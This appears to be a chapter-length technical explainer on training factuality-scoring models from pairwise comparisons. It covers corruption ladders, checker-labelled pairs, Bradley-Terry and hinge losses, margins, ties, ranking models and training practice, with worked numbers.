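Muhlgay and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, write the edits, using a separate prompt for each type of error. To encourage small edits, they had the model state the planned change before writing the new sentence. They kept a sentence only if a second model, trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, gave a probability above 0.6 that it contradicted the original (0.3 for wrong pronouns and similar errors). They also discarded sentences that a third model rated as much less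 likely per word than the original.

When the researchers checked samples by hand, 97% to 98% of the edited sentences were false and 94% to 97% were fluent, but only 84% to 87% were self-consistent. About one edit in 40 therefore produces a comparison between two equally accurate texts, which is tolerable. The roughly one in seven edits that contradict themselves are more worrying, because they reward a scorer for spotting the contradiction instead of checking the source.

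The mix of edits should resemble the mistakes made by the models the scorer will judge. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, used FActScore to find false statements in language models' outputs and counted the kinds of names and numbers in them. Numbers and dates had especially high error rates. They settled on three patterns: attributing something to the wrong person or place, changing a number, and inventing a plausible detail. If the mix is left to chance, some types of edit will be rare. Only 2% to 4% of the edits by Muhlgay and colleagues changed how events were linked, because few sentences allow it. *CECOR* (2026) targets even harder errors by splitting a claim that combines several facts into reasoning steps and falsifying one step.

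Editing may leave traces that a scorer can learn. In a ladder, the worse text always has more edits, and it may also have more machine-written words. Harmless edits help break this link between editing and being the worse text. For example, changing "voted to close" to "decided to shut" in Summary A gives an edited text that should still rank above B.

### Tiers of errors in radiology reports

A developer can also ask a language model for several versions of a text with different numbers of errors, instead of adding errors one at a time. For *RadReason*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write three new versions of each of 1,000 real chest X-ray reports: one with 0 or 1 errors, one with 2 or 3, and one with 4 or more. GPT-4 could add a false finding, omit a real one, get its location or severity wrong, or invent or omit a comparison with an earlier scan. It also listed its errors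 by type. This produced 3,968 labelled reports.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, without using pairs, to predict the number of errors of each type. On 200 reports whose errors six radiologists had counted, the model's total error counts agreed with the radiologists' at a Kendall's tau of 0.73, close to two methods that call GPT-4 for every report (0.74 and 0.75). Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.73 means that about 86% of pairs are in the right order. This is good evidence that a model can learn to grade from errors written on request. The training method also mattered a great deal, since ordinary supervised training reached only 0.50.

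Tiers are easy to turn into comparisons, but the labels are less reliable than those from a ladder. GPT-4 wrote the versions side by side, so the worst report need not contain the errors of the middle one. A report with four trivial errors can therefore rank below one with two dangerous errors, which is fine if the developer only counts errors but wrong if severity matters too. The middle tier can also differ from the top one by a single error, so if GPT-4 miscounts, the two may not differ at all.

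The steps of a ladder also differ in severity. Going from A to B changes a date, while going from C to E reverses the news. The order is still right, but a version's position on the ladder can't be used as its factuality score. Developers should vary the order of the edits between ladders so that serious errors don't always come last.

Qiu and colleagues sort their edits into obvious, moderate and subtle ones. These categories reflect how hard an error is to spot, not how much harm it does. For example, a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose can be both subtle and fatal.

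### Do scorers trained on inserted errors recognise natural ones?

*WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that checkers trained on artificial errors often do poorly on real outputs because real errors are distributed differently. In its comparison on nine datasets, the classifier of Kryściński and colleagues, which was trained on rule-based swaps and negations, had an average AUC of 66.7. AUC is the percentage of the time that a randomly chosen accurate text scores above a randomly chosen inaccurate one, so 50 is chance. The *WeCheck* checker, trained on real outputs, reached 84.8, though it was also a newer model with four times as many parameters.

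An error's subtlety seems to matter more than whether somebody inserted it. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that measure how close an answer is in meaning to its source. When the false answers were answers to other questions, the detectors' false positive rate was 0%. On subtle errors written by ChatGPT, it was 100%. The paper calls ChatGPT's errors real, but ChatGPT wrote them on request, so they were artificial too.

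The most encouraging result comes from *HalluPeer* (2026), which deals with false statements in peer reviews of scientific papers. A detector trained only on inserted errors found all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 real reviews, though a detector that misses one error in eight could occasionally find all 20 by chance. It also flagged 22.1% of the clean reviews (about 250), so most of its alarms were false. Its performance is still decent for ranking, since it would put a clean review above a flawed one in 78% of pairs and tie them in the rest. Its F1 score changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average when other models inserted the errors, so it hadn't merely learned patterns specific to the model that wrote its training errors.

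Qiu and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning on inserted errors helps a model recognise those error patterns but doesn't reliably improve its performance on other data. The errors were also fairly hard to spot. On altered encyclopedia passages and answers, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right about 84% of the time, and most of the others were right 50% to 70% of the time.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, give a reason to expect such mixed results. A detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, including where the benchmark's errors came from. A detector that does well on inserted errors therefore still needs to be tested on natural ones.

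### Letting checkers choose between real outputs

The other route starts with real outputs, so the errors are natural but the labels are uncertain. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, followed a simple version of it:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from a language model.
2. Score each answer by its share of supported claims.
3. Pair every answer with every other answer to the same prompt.
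4. Label the one with the higher share as better, and drop ties.

Comparing every pair of answers to the same prompt and leaving out ties gives $m\,n(n-1)/2 - k$ comparisons, where $m$ is the number of prompts, $n$ the number of answers per prompt and $k$ the number of ties. Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies for each of 288 people, enough for 12,960 pairs before removing ties. They scored the biographies with FActScore.

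They also tried a method that needs no reference. It turns each claim into a question, has a language model answer it 20 times, and measures how consistent the answers are. If 70% of the answers are 1955 and the rest are 1953, the claim's score is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Labels from FActScore led to larger improvements. Consistency is also a risky basis for a factuality label because a model can be consistently wrong.

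Tian and colleagues used the pairs to train language models to write more accurately, and the other studies of checker-made pairs below did the same. The pairs could also train a scorer, but the reported gains don't directly measure how good that scorer would be.

### Combining several imperfect metrics

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, used two lightweight metrics to judge which of two summaries was more faithful to its source. SBERTScore compares the meaning of sentences in the summary and the source, and SummaC tests whether the source supports the summary. Because their scores are on different scales, the researchers recorded only which summary each metric scored higher, then discarded every pair on which the metrics disagreed. This removed 27% to 37% of the pairs.

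They trained four language models on the remaining pairs and measured the factuality of the new summaries with a third metric, AlignScore. The table averages the results over the four models and two ways of generating pairs.

| Source of the labels | News articles (XSum) | Reddit posts (TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|
| No training on pairs | 72.6 | 88.8 |
| SBERTScore alone | 75.9 | 91.5 |
| SummaC alone | 78.1 | 90.7 |
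| Both, all pairs | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| Both, only pairs on which they agree | 82.7 | 92.9 |

Using two metrics with the filter gave better results than the better of the two alone in 15 of 16 settings. The filter's own benefit is less clear, since it improved results in 11 of the 16 settings and much of its average gain on news came from one model, BART. AlignScore is also an automatic checker, so all three metrics could share a mistake that these figures don't reveal.

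A rough calculation shows why agreement should help. Suppose both metrics pick the right summary with probability $p$ and make their mistakes independently. They disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and a disagreement rate of 30% corresponds to $p = 0.82$. When they agree, they are right with probability

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2} = 0.95.$$

The filter would then cut the share of wrong labels from 18% to 5%. It wouldn't reduce that share at all if the metrics always made the same mistakes, so two metrics that work differently are more useful than two versions of the same one.

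### Which pairs to keep

As with human comparisons, the two texts should be similar in length, or the scorer may learn to prefer short ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues required the lengths to differ by no more than 10% and the shares of supported claims to differ by more than 0.1. About 3,700 of roughly 4,000 prompts had a suitable pair among their ten answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same rule for one of its baselines, choosing from eight answers the pair with the largest factuality gap among those that differed in length by less than 10%.

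A minimum gap protects against checker mistakes. If two answers have 20 claims each and their shares differ by 0.05, a single mistake can create the whole difference. With a gap above 0.1, at least three claims separate them, so two mistakes can't reverse the order. The measured gap is probably still larger than the true one, because picking the widest of many gaps favours pairs whose gaps were widened by checker mistakes. It is safer to use only the order of the two answers and ignore the size of the gap.

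Two texts matched for length can still differ in how informative they are. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues said he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. A checker that only verifies claims gives such an answer a high score.

Pairs with a narrow factual gap can teach a model more than pairs with a wide one. Ye and colleagues trained BART on pairs of news summaries with different degrees of similarity. Nearly identical pairs raised its AlignScore from 61.9 to 86.6, while pairs that shared little wording raised it only to 72.0, despite a much larger factual gap. When two texts differ in many ways, a model can tell them apart without learning anything about facts. A graded scorer also has to distinguish between texts that are almost equally accurate, and its training data won't include such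 pairs if the developer keeps only the most extreme pair for each prompt. I expect the best pairs to be alike in length and wording, with a mix of wide and narrow factual gaps.

### What checkers get wrong

Random mistakes in the labels partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a scorer will learn systematic ones. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) used human-labelled claims to look for systematic mistakes in five checkers, including GPT-4 Turbo and three MiniCheck models.

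The two best checkers had almost the same accuracy, 76% and 77% with both classes counted equally, but they often rejected different claims. On 5 of 14 datasets, both checkers rejected fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. The choice of checker therefore determines which errors the scorer will learn about.

All five checkers relied heavily on how much wording a claim shared with its source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the false claims that closely copied the source's phrasing. They also tended to reject true claims that paraphrased it freely. Because the checkers share this bias, requiring them to agree won't remove it, and a scorer trained on their labels may learn to reward copying. Pairing texts with a similar amount of copied wording should reduce the problem.

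Long sources cause another error. Some checkers split a document into chunks and test a claim against each chunk separately, so they can't verify a claim that combines facts from distant parts. When Godbole and Jia made one checker split documents this way, it rejected more of the claims whose wording matched the whole document better than it matched any single chunk.

These checkers date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but a developer should still check any replacement for the same patterns.

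### Combining the two routes

The two routes largely make up for each other's weaknesses. Checkers often miss small errors in copied text, but ladders include such errors with reliable labels. Ladders lack the errors that models make naturally, which are common in real outputs. It therefore makes sense to train on ladders first and then on real outputs labelled by several checkers.

The best support for this sequence comes from Wu and colleagues. They first trained their checker to decide whether one text follows from another, using human-labelled sentence pairs. They then trained it on real outputs, with labels that combined three automatic metrics. The average AUC was 80.3 after the first stage alone, 84.8 after both stages, and 68.5 after the second alone, so the noisy labels on real outputs improved a checker that had been through the first stage but worked poorly on their own. This evidence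 is indirect, because the first stage didn't use ladders and the labels were verdicts on single texts instead of comparisons.

The choice of real outputs mattered too. Adding only summaries in the second stage raised the average from 80.3 to 84.6, while adding only dialogue from older, weaker models lowered it to 77.8. The outputs should come from models similar to the ones the scorer will judge.

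For the first stage, a developer could build four-step ladders from verified texts, have several language models write the edits, and use all six pairs from each ladder. For the second, the developer could sample eight to ten answers per prompt and keep pairs of similar length on which at least two different kinds of checker agree. The developer would still need a smaller set of human comparisons, collected under a clear policy on severity, to settle whether C or D is better. Some of these comparisons should stay out of training so that they can be used to choose the proportion of ladders to real outputs. The right proportion is unknown, and the developer can only find it by trying several mixtures and comparing the resulting scorers with human judgements of real outputs.

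## Training on the comparisons: the losses, the model and a worked step

A developer can train on comparisons from people, ladders or checkers using existing methods for reward models. A reward model also learns from pairs, and it scores a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. Few researchers have trained factuality scorers this way, so most of the results below come from reward modelling and other related tasks.

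### One network, one number

The usual design, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from a trained language model. The model reads the source and the text as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers at each token. Normally it uses these vectors to predict the next token. The developer instead takes the vector $h$ at the last token and passes it through a linear head, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

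$$f(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b.$$

The last token is the natural choice because a language model of this type processes text from left to right, so only the last position comes after the whole source and the whole text. If factuality is judged against the world rather than a given document, the developer should also include retrieved evidence in $x$. Otherwise the scorer can rely only on what the language model learned in training.

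To train on Summary A against Summary B, the developer runs the network on the article twice, once with each summary, using the same weights. The loss uses only the gap $\Delta = f(A) - f(B)$. Swapping the summaries turns $\Delta$ into $-\Delta$, so the predicted preference reverses exactly. The constant $b$ cancels, as does anything else that adds the same amount to both scores.

A model that reads both summaries in one prompt and picks the winner offers no such guarantee, because it can favour whichever summary comes second. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) trained judges of this type on about 6,800 pairs of chatbot answers and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs. Training on each pair in both orders raised a judge's accuracy from 86.8% to 88.1%, and the best judge reached 90.0%. The best one-number scorer trained only on the same pairs reached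 92.7%. The human annotators had a slight position bias, preferring the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. A one-number scorer can't learn this bias because its input doesn't show which answer came second, so the bias only adds some noise to its labels.

After training, the scorer no longer needs pairs. The function $f$ takes one text and its source and returns a number. Wang and colleagues estimate that each run takes about as much compute as generating one token. Ranking ten drafts takes ten runs, whereas a judge that compares every pair needs 45 comparisons.

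### From the Bradley-Terry model to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each text a positive strength, $e^{f}$, and assumes that judges prefer A to B with a probability equal to A's share of the combined strength. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by $e^{f(A)}$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{f(A)}}{e^{f(A)} + e^{f(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(A) - f(B))}} = \sigma(\Delta),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

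Training looks for the weights that make the judges' actual answers as probable as possible. If the answers are independent, their joint probability is the product of $\sigma(\Delta)$ over all pairs, with $\Delta$ always the better text's score minus the worse one's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise. Each pair then contributes

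$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(f(A) - f(B))}\right).$$

This is the logistic loss. A pair with equal scores costs 0.693, a pair in the right order by 3 points costs 0.049, and a pair in the wrong order by 3 points costs 3.049. The slope of the loss in the gap is

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is minus the probability that the scorer currently assigns to the wrong answer. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the scorer has most wrong. The slope never goes beyond $-1$, which limits how much damage a mislabelled pair can do.

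The slope never reaches zero either. If a scorer already puts every training pair in the right order, doubling all its scores lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) proves a version of this for a related loss and concludes that the problem has no finite solution without a penalty on large values. In practice, stopping training early also keeps the scores from growing too large.

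The hinge loss does stop:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; m - (f(A) - f(B))\right).$$

Its slope is $-1$ until the gap reaches the margin $m$ and zero after that. It has no reading as a probability. A developer can also put a margin into the logistic loss, as $\log(1 + e^{-(\Delta - m)})$, which behaves like the plain version with the curve moved $m$ points to the right. (Whether a loss leads to the right order given unlimited data is a separate matter.)

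### One step with numbers

Suppose A is the better summary, but the untrained scorer gives $f(A) = 0.2$ and $f(B) = 0.5$. The gap $f(A) - f(B)$ is $-0.3$, the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{0.3}) = 0.854$, and its slope with respect to the gap is $-0.574$. The gap rises with $f(A)$ and falls with $f(B)$, so the loss has slope $-0.574$ in A's score and $+0.574$ in B's. Gradient descent moves each score against its slope. A step of size 1 gives $f(A) = 0.774$ and $f(B) = -0.074$, which puts the pair in the right order and lowers the loss to 0.356.

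| Loss | Before the step | Slope | New $f(A)$ | New $f(B)$ | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.854 | −0.574 | 0.774 | −0.074 | 0.356 |
| Logistic, margin 1 | 1.541 | −0.786 | 0.986 | −0.286 | 0.567 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 1.300 | −1.000 | 1.200 | −0.500 | 0.000 |

The gap of 1.7 exceeds the margin, so the hinge loss and its gradient are now zero for this pair. The plain logistic loss would keep widening the gap, with a slope of $-0.300$ at the next step.

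Real training changes the network's weights, and the scores only move as far as the weights take them. Consider an update to the linear head alone. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)\,(h_A - h_B)$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the gap by

$$\eta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\lVert h_A - h_B \rVert^2.$$

The step in the table corresponds to a squared distance of 2 between the two vectors. If A and B differ only in "12 March" and "21 March", their vectors may be almost identical. At a squared distance of 0.02, the same step would move the gap from $-0.3$ to about $-0.289$, and B would still score higher. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) identifies this as a general bias of the Bradley-Terry loss. If the scorer gets two pairs equally wrong, the pair with more similar texts gets the weaker update.

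This is awkward for corruption ladders, whose neighbouring versions differ by one small edit. Such pairs are still worth including, since Ye and colleagues got their largest gains from nearly identical summaries. But a developer should expect one-error pairs to take longer to learn and should track accuracy on them separately, because average accuracy can be good even if the scorer has only learned to rank pairs with wide gaps. Giving one-error pairs more weight in the loss may help.

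### Margins

Meta introduced the margin into reward modelling with its Llama 2 models. Annotators had rated how much better one answer was than the other, and the loss required a larger gap between the two scores for "significantly better" than for "slightly better". According to Lambert, the team dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

For factuality, the obvious margin is the difference in error count. On the Aldery ladder, that would be 1 for A against B, 2 for A against C and 3 for A against E. Scores of 0, −1, −2 and −3 satisfy all these margins, but the margins also push the scorer towards counting errors. The step from C to E reverses the council's decision, yet it gets the same margin as a wrong date. The scorer can still learn a wider gap there, but the margin doesn't require one. Ladder labels hold however the errors are weighted, and margins based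 on error counts lose some of that advantage.

In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) tried a margin of this type on maths tutors' replies. Annotators had marked which of eight desirable features each reply had, such as giving guidance without revealing the answer, and the margin for a pair was the difference between the two replies' feature counts. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 4,521 pairs. The 482 test pairs each contained a novice teacher's reply and an expert's improved version of it.

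| Training | Accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Without margin | 0.80 | 2.60 |
| With margin | 0.79 | 7.68 |

The difference in accuracy is about five pairs, which is well within chance. The margin tripled the gaps between scores but left the ranking about as accurate as before. Multiplying every score by three would also triple the gaps.

Another way to use the strength of a preference is to multiply the loss by it, so that a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 1, 3 and 10 but calls them margins. Wang and colleagues got 91.5% on RewardBench with the plain loss, 91.5% with a margin and 92.7% with weights. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adopted weights because of that result.

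Later results favour weights only slightly. Afsharrad and colleagues compared weights with margins on three base models, two training sets and two benchmarks, and weights did better in seven of the twelve comparisons and worse in five. Weights have a drawback for factuality. Pairs with a wide factual gap probably tend to have dissimilar texts, which already get stronger updates, and weighting by strength would increase those updates further.

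The largest gain from a margin came on a task closer to factuality. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scored role-playing chatbots on whether their replies fit the character's identity and background. Its margin requires no annotation because it is the language-modelling loss of the worse reply minus that of the better one. The margin is therefore large when the network assigns the better reply a higher probability. Agreement with human preferences rose from 56.5% with the plain loss to 68.6% with the margin and an extra training term that preserved the network's ability to write. Without the extra term, agreement was 65.0%.

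However, this kind of margin is risky for factuality. When the truth is surprising and the error plausible, the network assigns the false text a higher probability, so the margin turns negative and the scorer learns less from the pair. This favours the network's probabilities over the label, which makes sense for noisy judgements of style but not for a ladder whose labels are almost all correct. The plain logistic loss is the better default unless a pilot shows a clear benefit from the margin.

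### Ties and degrees of preference

Most reward-model training doesn't allow ties. Wang and colleagues didn't let annotators rate two answers as equally good. Annotators still disagreed enough that the average preference rounded to zero for 22% of pairs, which were discarded. Dropping such pairs is reasonable, since disagreement isn't evidence that the answers are equally good.

A genuine tie is more useful. If a judge has checked two summaries and found both fully accurate, but one sounds far more confident, training on the pair teaches the scorer to ignore confidence. The harmless edits in a ladder give such ties with no extra work. Ties from automatic checkers are less trustworthy. A checker that counts supported claims scores B and D equally, and training on that tie would teach the scorer to ignore D's reversal of the news.

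The simplest way to train on a tie is to count it as half a win for each text:

$$L_{\text{tie}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + e^{-\Delta}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + e^{\Delta}).$$

The slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which pulls the scores together and is zero when they are equal. With starting scores of 0.2 and 0.5, one step of size 1 gives 0.274 and 0.426. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that this treatment of ties violates the model's assumption of two outcomes but can work well for estimating strengths rather than probabilities.

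Statisticians have also built ties into the model itself. Rao and Kupper added a threshold $\eta$ in 1967:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta - \eta), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(\Delta + \eta) - \sigma(\Delta - \eta).$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, two texts with equal scores tie 24% of the time, and two texts whose scores differ by 2 tie 11% of the time. The loss for a decided pair, $-\log \sigma(\Delta - \eta)$, is the logistic loss with a constant margin. A developer who uses a constant margin and discards the ties is therefore using this model's loss for decided pairs but not its loss for ties.

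Davidson's version of 1970 instead adds a term to the denominator:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}, \qquad \pi = e^{f}.$$

The number $\nu$ sets how common ties are. The odds of A winning rather than B stay at $e^{\Delta}$, so the Bradley-Terry model still holds for pairs that don't tie. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that Rao and Kupper's model lacks this property.

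There is little evidence that either model improves a scorer. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties, but its tests included no human-labelled ties. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), Davidson's model fitted the data significantly worse than simple rules such as counting a tie as half a win for each side. Half-wins therefore seem good enough to start with.

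Afsharrad and colleagues extend the threshold idea to degrees of preference. They divide the range of possible gaps into seven intervals, from "much worse" through a tie to "much better", and learn the boundaries along with the scores, so nobody has to decide how wide a gap "much better" requires. With symmetric boundaries, the method beat margins, weights and a third hand-set method in 7 of the 12 settings, a modest advantage in ordering texts. It was much better at predicting the strength of a preference, coming within one level on 72.5% of held-out pairs. Scorers trained with the hand-set methods reached 48.7% at best, even with boundaries fitted afterwards.

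They also report that when the scorer got a pair wrong, the average gap between the two scores was 87% smaller than with the plain loss. Part of that drop may be because the penalty on the boundaries keeps all the scores small, but that can't explain the fall in errors from 433 to 282.

A developer who doesn't trust the named levels can use only their order. *ResponseRank* (2025) ranks the comparisons by strength and trains the scorer to give wider gaps to the stronger ones. A comparison without strength information gets the ordinary logistic loss. Ranking by strength would add nothing on a ladder, because a scorer that puts A, B and E in the right order already gives A against E a wider gap than A against B.

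### More than two outputs

If a judge has ranked all the outputs for a prompt, the developer can train on the whole ranking at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best of all $K$ texts, then the best of the rest, and so on. With the texts numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{f(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{f(y_j)}},$$

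and the loss is $-\log P$. For $K = 2$ this is the Bradley-Terry model again. If A, B and C score 1, 0.5 and 0, the judge picks A first with probability 0.506 and then B over C with probability 0.622, so the ranking has a probability of 0.315 and a loss of 1.15.

Complete rankings are uncommon in factuality data. A best-worst choice leaves the two middle texts unordered, and a judge may be unable to say whether C or D is worse. The standard model also doesn't allow ties, though *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) adds them. Training on pairs needs no special treatment for these cases, because the developer leaves out any pair whose order is unsettled.

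### Batches, splits and passes

Pairs from one prompt are closely related. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) used human rankings of four to nine outputs per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. According to Lambert, mixing these pairs at random into the training data made the scorer overfit, meaning it memorised the training texts instead of learning what made some better than others. This happened because, with nine outputs, each text occurs in eight pairs, so the scorer trains on it eight times in a single pass through the data.

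The remedy is to put all pairs from a prompt into the same batch (the group of examples behind one update) and average their losses. The prompt then produces one update, and a prompt with nine outputs counts as much as one with four. This also saves computation because the network processes each output only once. Nine outputs take 9 runs, compared with 72 for processing the 36 pairs separately.

All pairs from a prompt should also go on the same side of the split between training and test data, together with any other prompts about the same source. If A against B is in the training set and A against C is in the test set, a scorer can get the second pair right by memorizing that A won. Fang and colleagues' scorer with the plain logistic loss matched human judgments on 62.2% of pairs about characters in its training data, but on only 50.8% of pairs about new characters, which is about chance.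 Testing it only on familiar characters would have hidden its failure to generalize.

Advice varies on how many passes to make over the data, or epochs. The OpenAI researchers trained for one epoch because training for longer quickly worsened the loss on held-out data, and Lambert calls one epoch the most common practice. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists several projects that did well with two or more. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), accuracy on held-out pairs hadn't fallen much even after five.

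Loss and accuracy measure different things, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. If all the scores double, every pair keeps its order and accuracy stays the same. But a held-out pair that was wrong by 1 point is now wrong by 2, and its loss rises from 1.31 to 2.13. A developer who only needs an order can watch pairwise accuracy on held-out prompts and stop training when it no longer rises, usually after one or two epochs. If the size of the gaps will matter later, the held-out loss is worth watching too.

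The order of the training pairs may also matter. In *Training Curricula for Open Domain Answer Re-Ranking*, MacAvaney, Nardini and colleagues (2020) gave easy examples more weight early in training and gradually evened out the weights. A search model trained this way put a correct answer first up to 9% more often. On a ladder, the easy pairs are those several errors apart, so a developer could start by emphasising A against E and bring in the one-error pairs later. Nobody seems to have tried this for factuality. One-error pairs already produce weak updates, so they should get their full weight well before training ends.

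### What the missing ratings cost

A ranking loss can do better than training on ratings, even though it ignores how far apart two items are. Demiroglu, Unal and colleagues (2025) found this for medical images in *Prompt-Conditioned FiLM and Multi-Scale Fusion on MedSigLIP for Low-Dose CT Quality Assessment*. Radiologists had rated the quality of 1,000 training images and 300 test images from 0 to 4. The researchers trained the same model twice, once to minimise the squared error between its scores and the ratings, and once with a logistic ranking loss on pairs of images with different ratings.

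| Loss | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.9411 | 0.9425 | 0.8044 |
| Pairwise ranking | 0.9575 | 0.9561 | 0.8301 |

If ties are ignored, the tau values mean the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 90% to 91.5%. The researchers suggest that noise in the ratings affects order less than exact values. But this model had advantages that a factuality scorer would lack. Its pairs came from ratings, and any two images could form a pair, whereas factuality comparisons usually stay within one prompt. The researchers also chose the final version by how closely its scores matched the ratings, which is impossible without ratings.

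Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because their annotators rated each answer and also compared the two answers. Training on the ratings gave 93.0% on RewardBench. Training on the comparisons gave 92.7% when they were weighted and 91.5% when they were not. Training on the ratings first and then on the weighted comparisons gave 93.7%. Ratings are therefore worth using if they exist, but a scorer trained without them orders texts almost as well.

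Macina and colleagues tested another substitute for ratings. They trained a separate yes/no classifier for each feature of a good tutor's reply and added up the predictions. The total was higher for the expert's reply in 66% of pairs, compared with 80% for the scorer trained on comparisons derived from the same annotations. The classifiers were about a tenth of the scorer's size, so the difference in size may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that adding up several noisy predictions doesn't necessarily produce a good score.

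### The training loop

The listing below uses the plain logistic loss without a margin, counts ties as half-wins, and gives every prompt equal weight.

```
split the prompts into training and held-out sets, keeping shared sources together

repeat for each epoch:
    for each batch of training prompts:
        for each prompt x in the batch:
            for each output y of x:
                score[y] = head(network(x, y))      # one run per output
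            for each judged pair (a, b) of outputs of x:
                gap = score[a] - score[b]
                if a is more accurate than b:
                    pair_loss[a, b] = log(1 + exp(-gap))
                if a and b are tied:
                    pair_loss[a, b] = (log(1 + exp(-gap)) + log(1 + exp(gap))) / 2
            prompt_loss[x] = average of pair_loss over the pairs of x
        adjust network and head to reduce the average prompt_loss
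    measure pairwise accuracy on the held-out prompts
    save this version if it is the best so far; stop if accuracy no longer rises
```

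## When the learned order matches true accuracy

A scorer can fit its training comparisons well and still put texts in the wrong order. It learns from what judges chose, and their choices reveal true accuracy only under certain conditions. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call the goal order consistency. If $r(y)$ is the true accuracy of output $y$, a scorer $f$ is order-consistent when

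$$(f(y_1) - f(y_2))\,(r(y_1) - r(y_2)) > 0$$

for any two outputs that differ in accuracy. (Here both outputs answer the same prompt, because comparisons within a prompt can't detect a constant added to all its scores.)

Nobody observes $r$, so a developer can't check this inequality directly. A developer can reasonably expect it to hold if the judges share one scale and are right more often than not, the comparisons link the texts, and the loss suits the way judges disagree.

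### Judges who share one scale

A scorer gives each text one number, so its preferences can't run in a circle. The majority preferences of a group can, even if every member is perfectly consistent. Take Summaries C and D of the Aldery article and a new one:

> F: Aldery's county council voted on 21 March to close the Mill Lane bridge after engineer Ana Ruiz found cracks in three of its supports.

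F has three small errors (the type of council, the date and the number of supports). C has the wrong date and the wrong engineer, and D reverses the decision. Three judges apply different policies:

| Judge's policy | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the errors | D | C | F |
| A reversed decision is worst; otherwise count | C | F | D |
| Naming the wrong person is worst, then a reversed decision | F | D | C |

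Two of the three judges prefer D to C, two prefer C to F, and two prefer F to D. No three scores can reproduce this cycle of preferences. If the training data contain all these choices in equal numbers, each summary wins half of its comparisons, and the logistic loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, even though none of the judges considers the summaries tied. Hiring more judges with the same mix of policies doesn't fix this, but telling all the judges to use the same policy does.

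Majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle when, for example, output A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a model that gives each output one number can represent majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. If no output beats all the others, there must be a cycle somewhere. Even if one output does, there can still be a cycle among the rest. A cycle among the bad drafts doesn't matter to a developer who only wants the best of ten, but any cycle is a problem for a graded scorer because it has to put all the outputs in order.

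*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows, but this requires many outputs as well as varied judges. If three judges rank three outputs at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle, and the figure stays below 9% with any larger number of random judges. Judges of factuality also share a source and usually a set of instructions, so their rankings are far from random. On a corruption ladder, they have no reason to disagree. Cycles are most likely where judges have to weigh the number of errors against their severity.

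### Judges who are right more often than not

Sun and colleagues assume that a judge picks the more accurate output with a probability that rises from 50% towards 100% as the gap in true accuracy grows. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case, which follows if each judge's random error on each output has a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability follows a slightly different curve but still rises with the gap. The exact shape of the curve matters much less for getting the order right than whether the probability stays above 50%.

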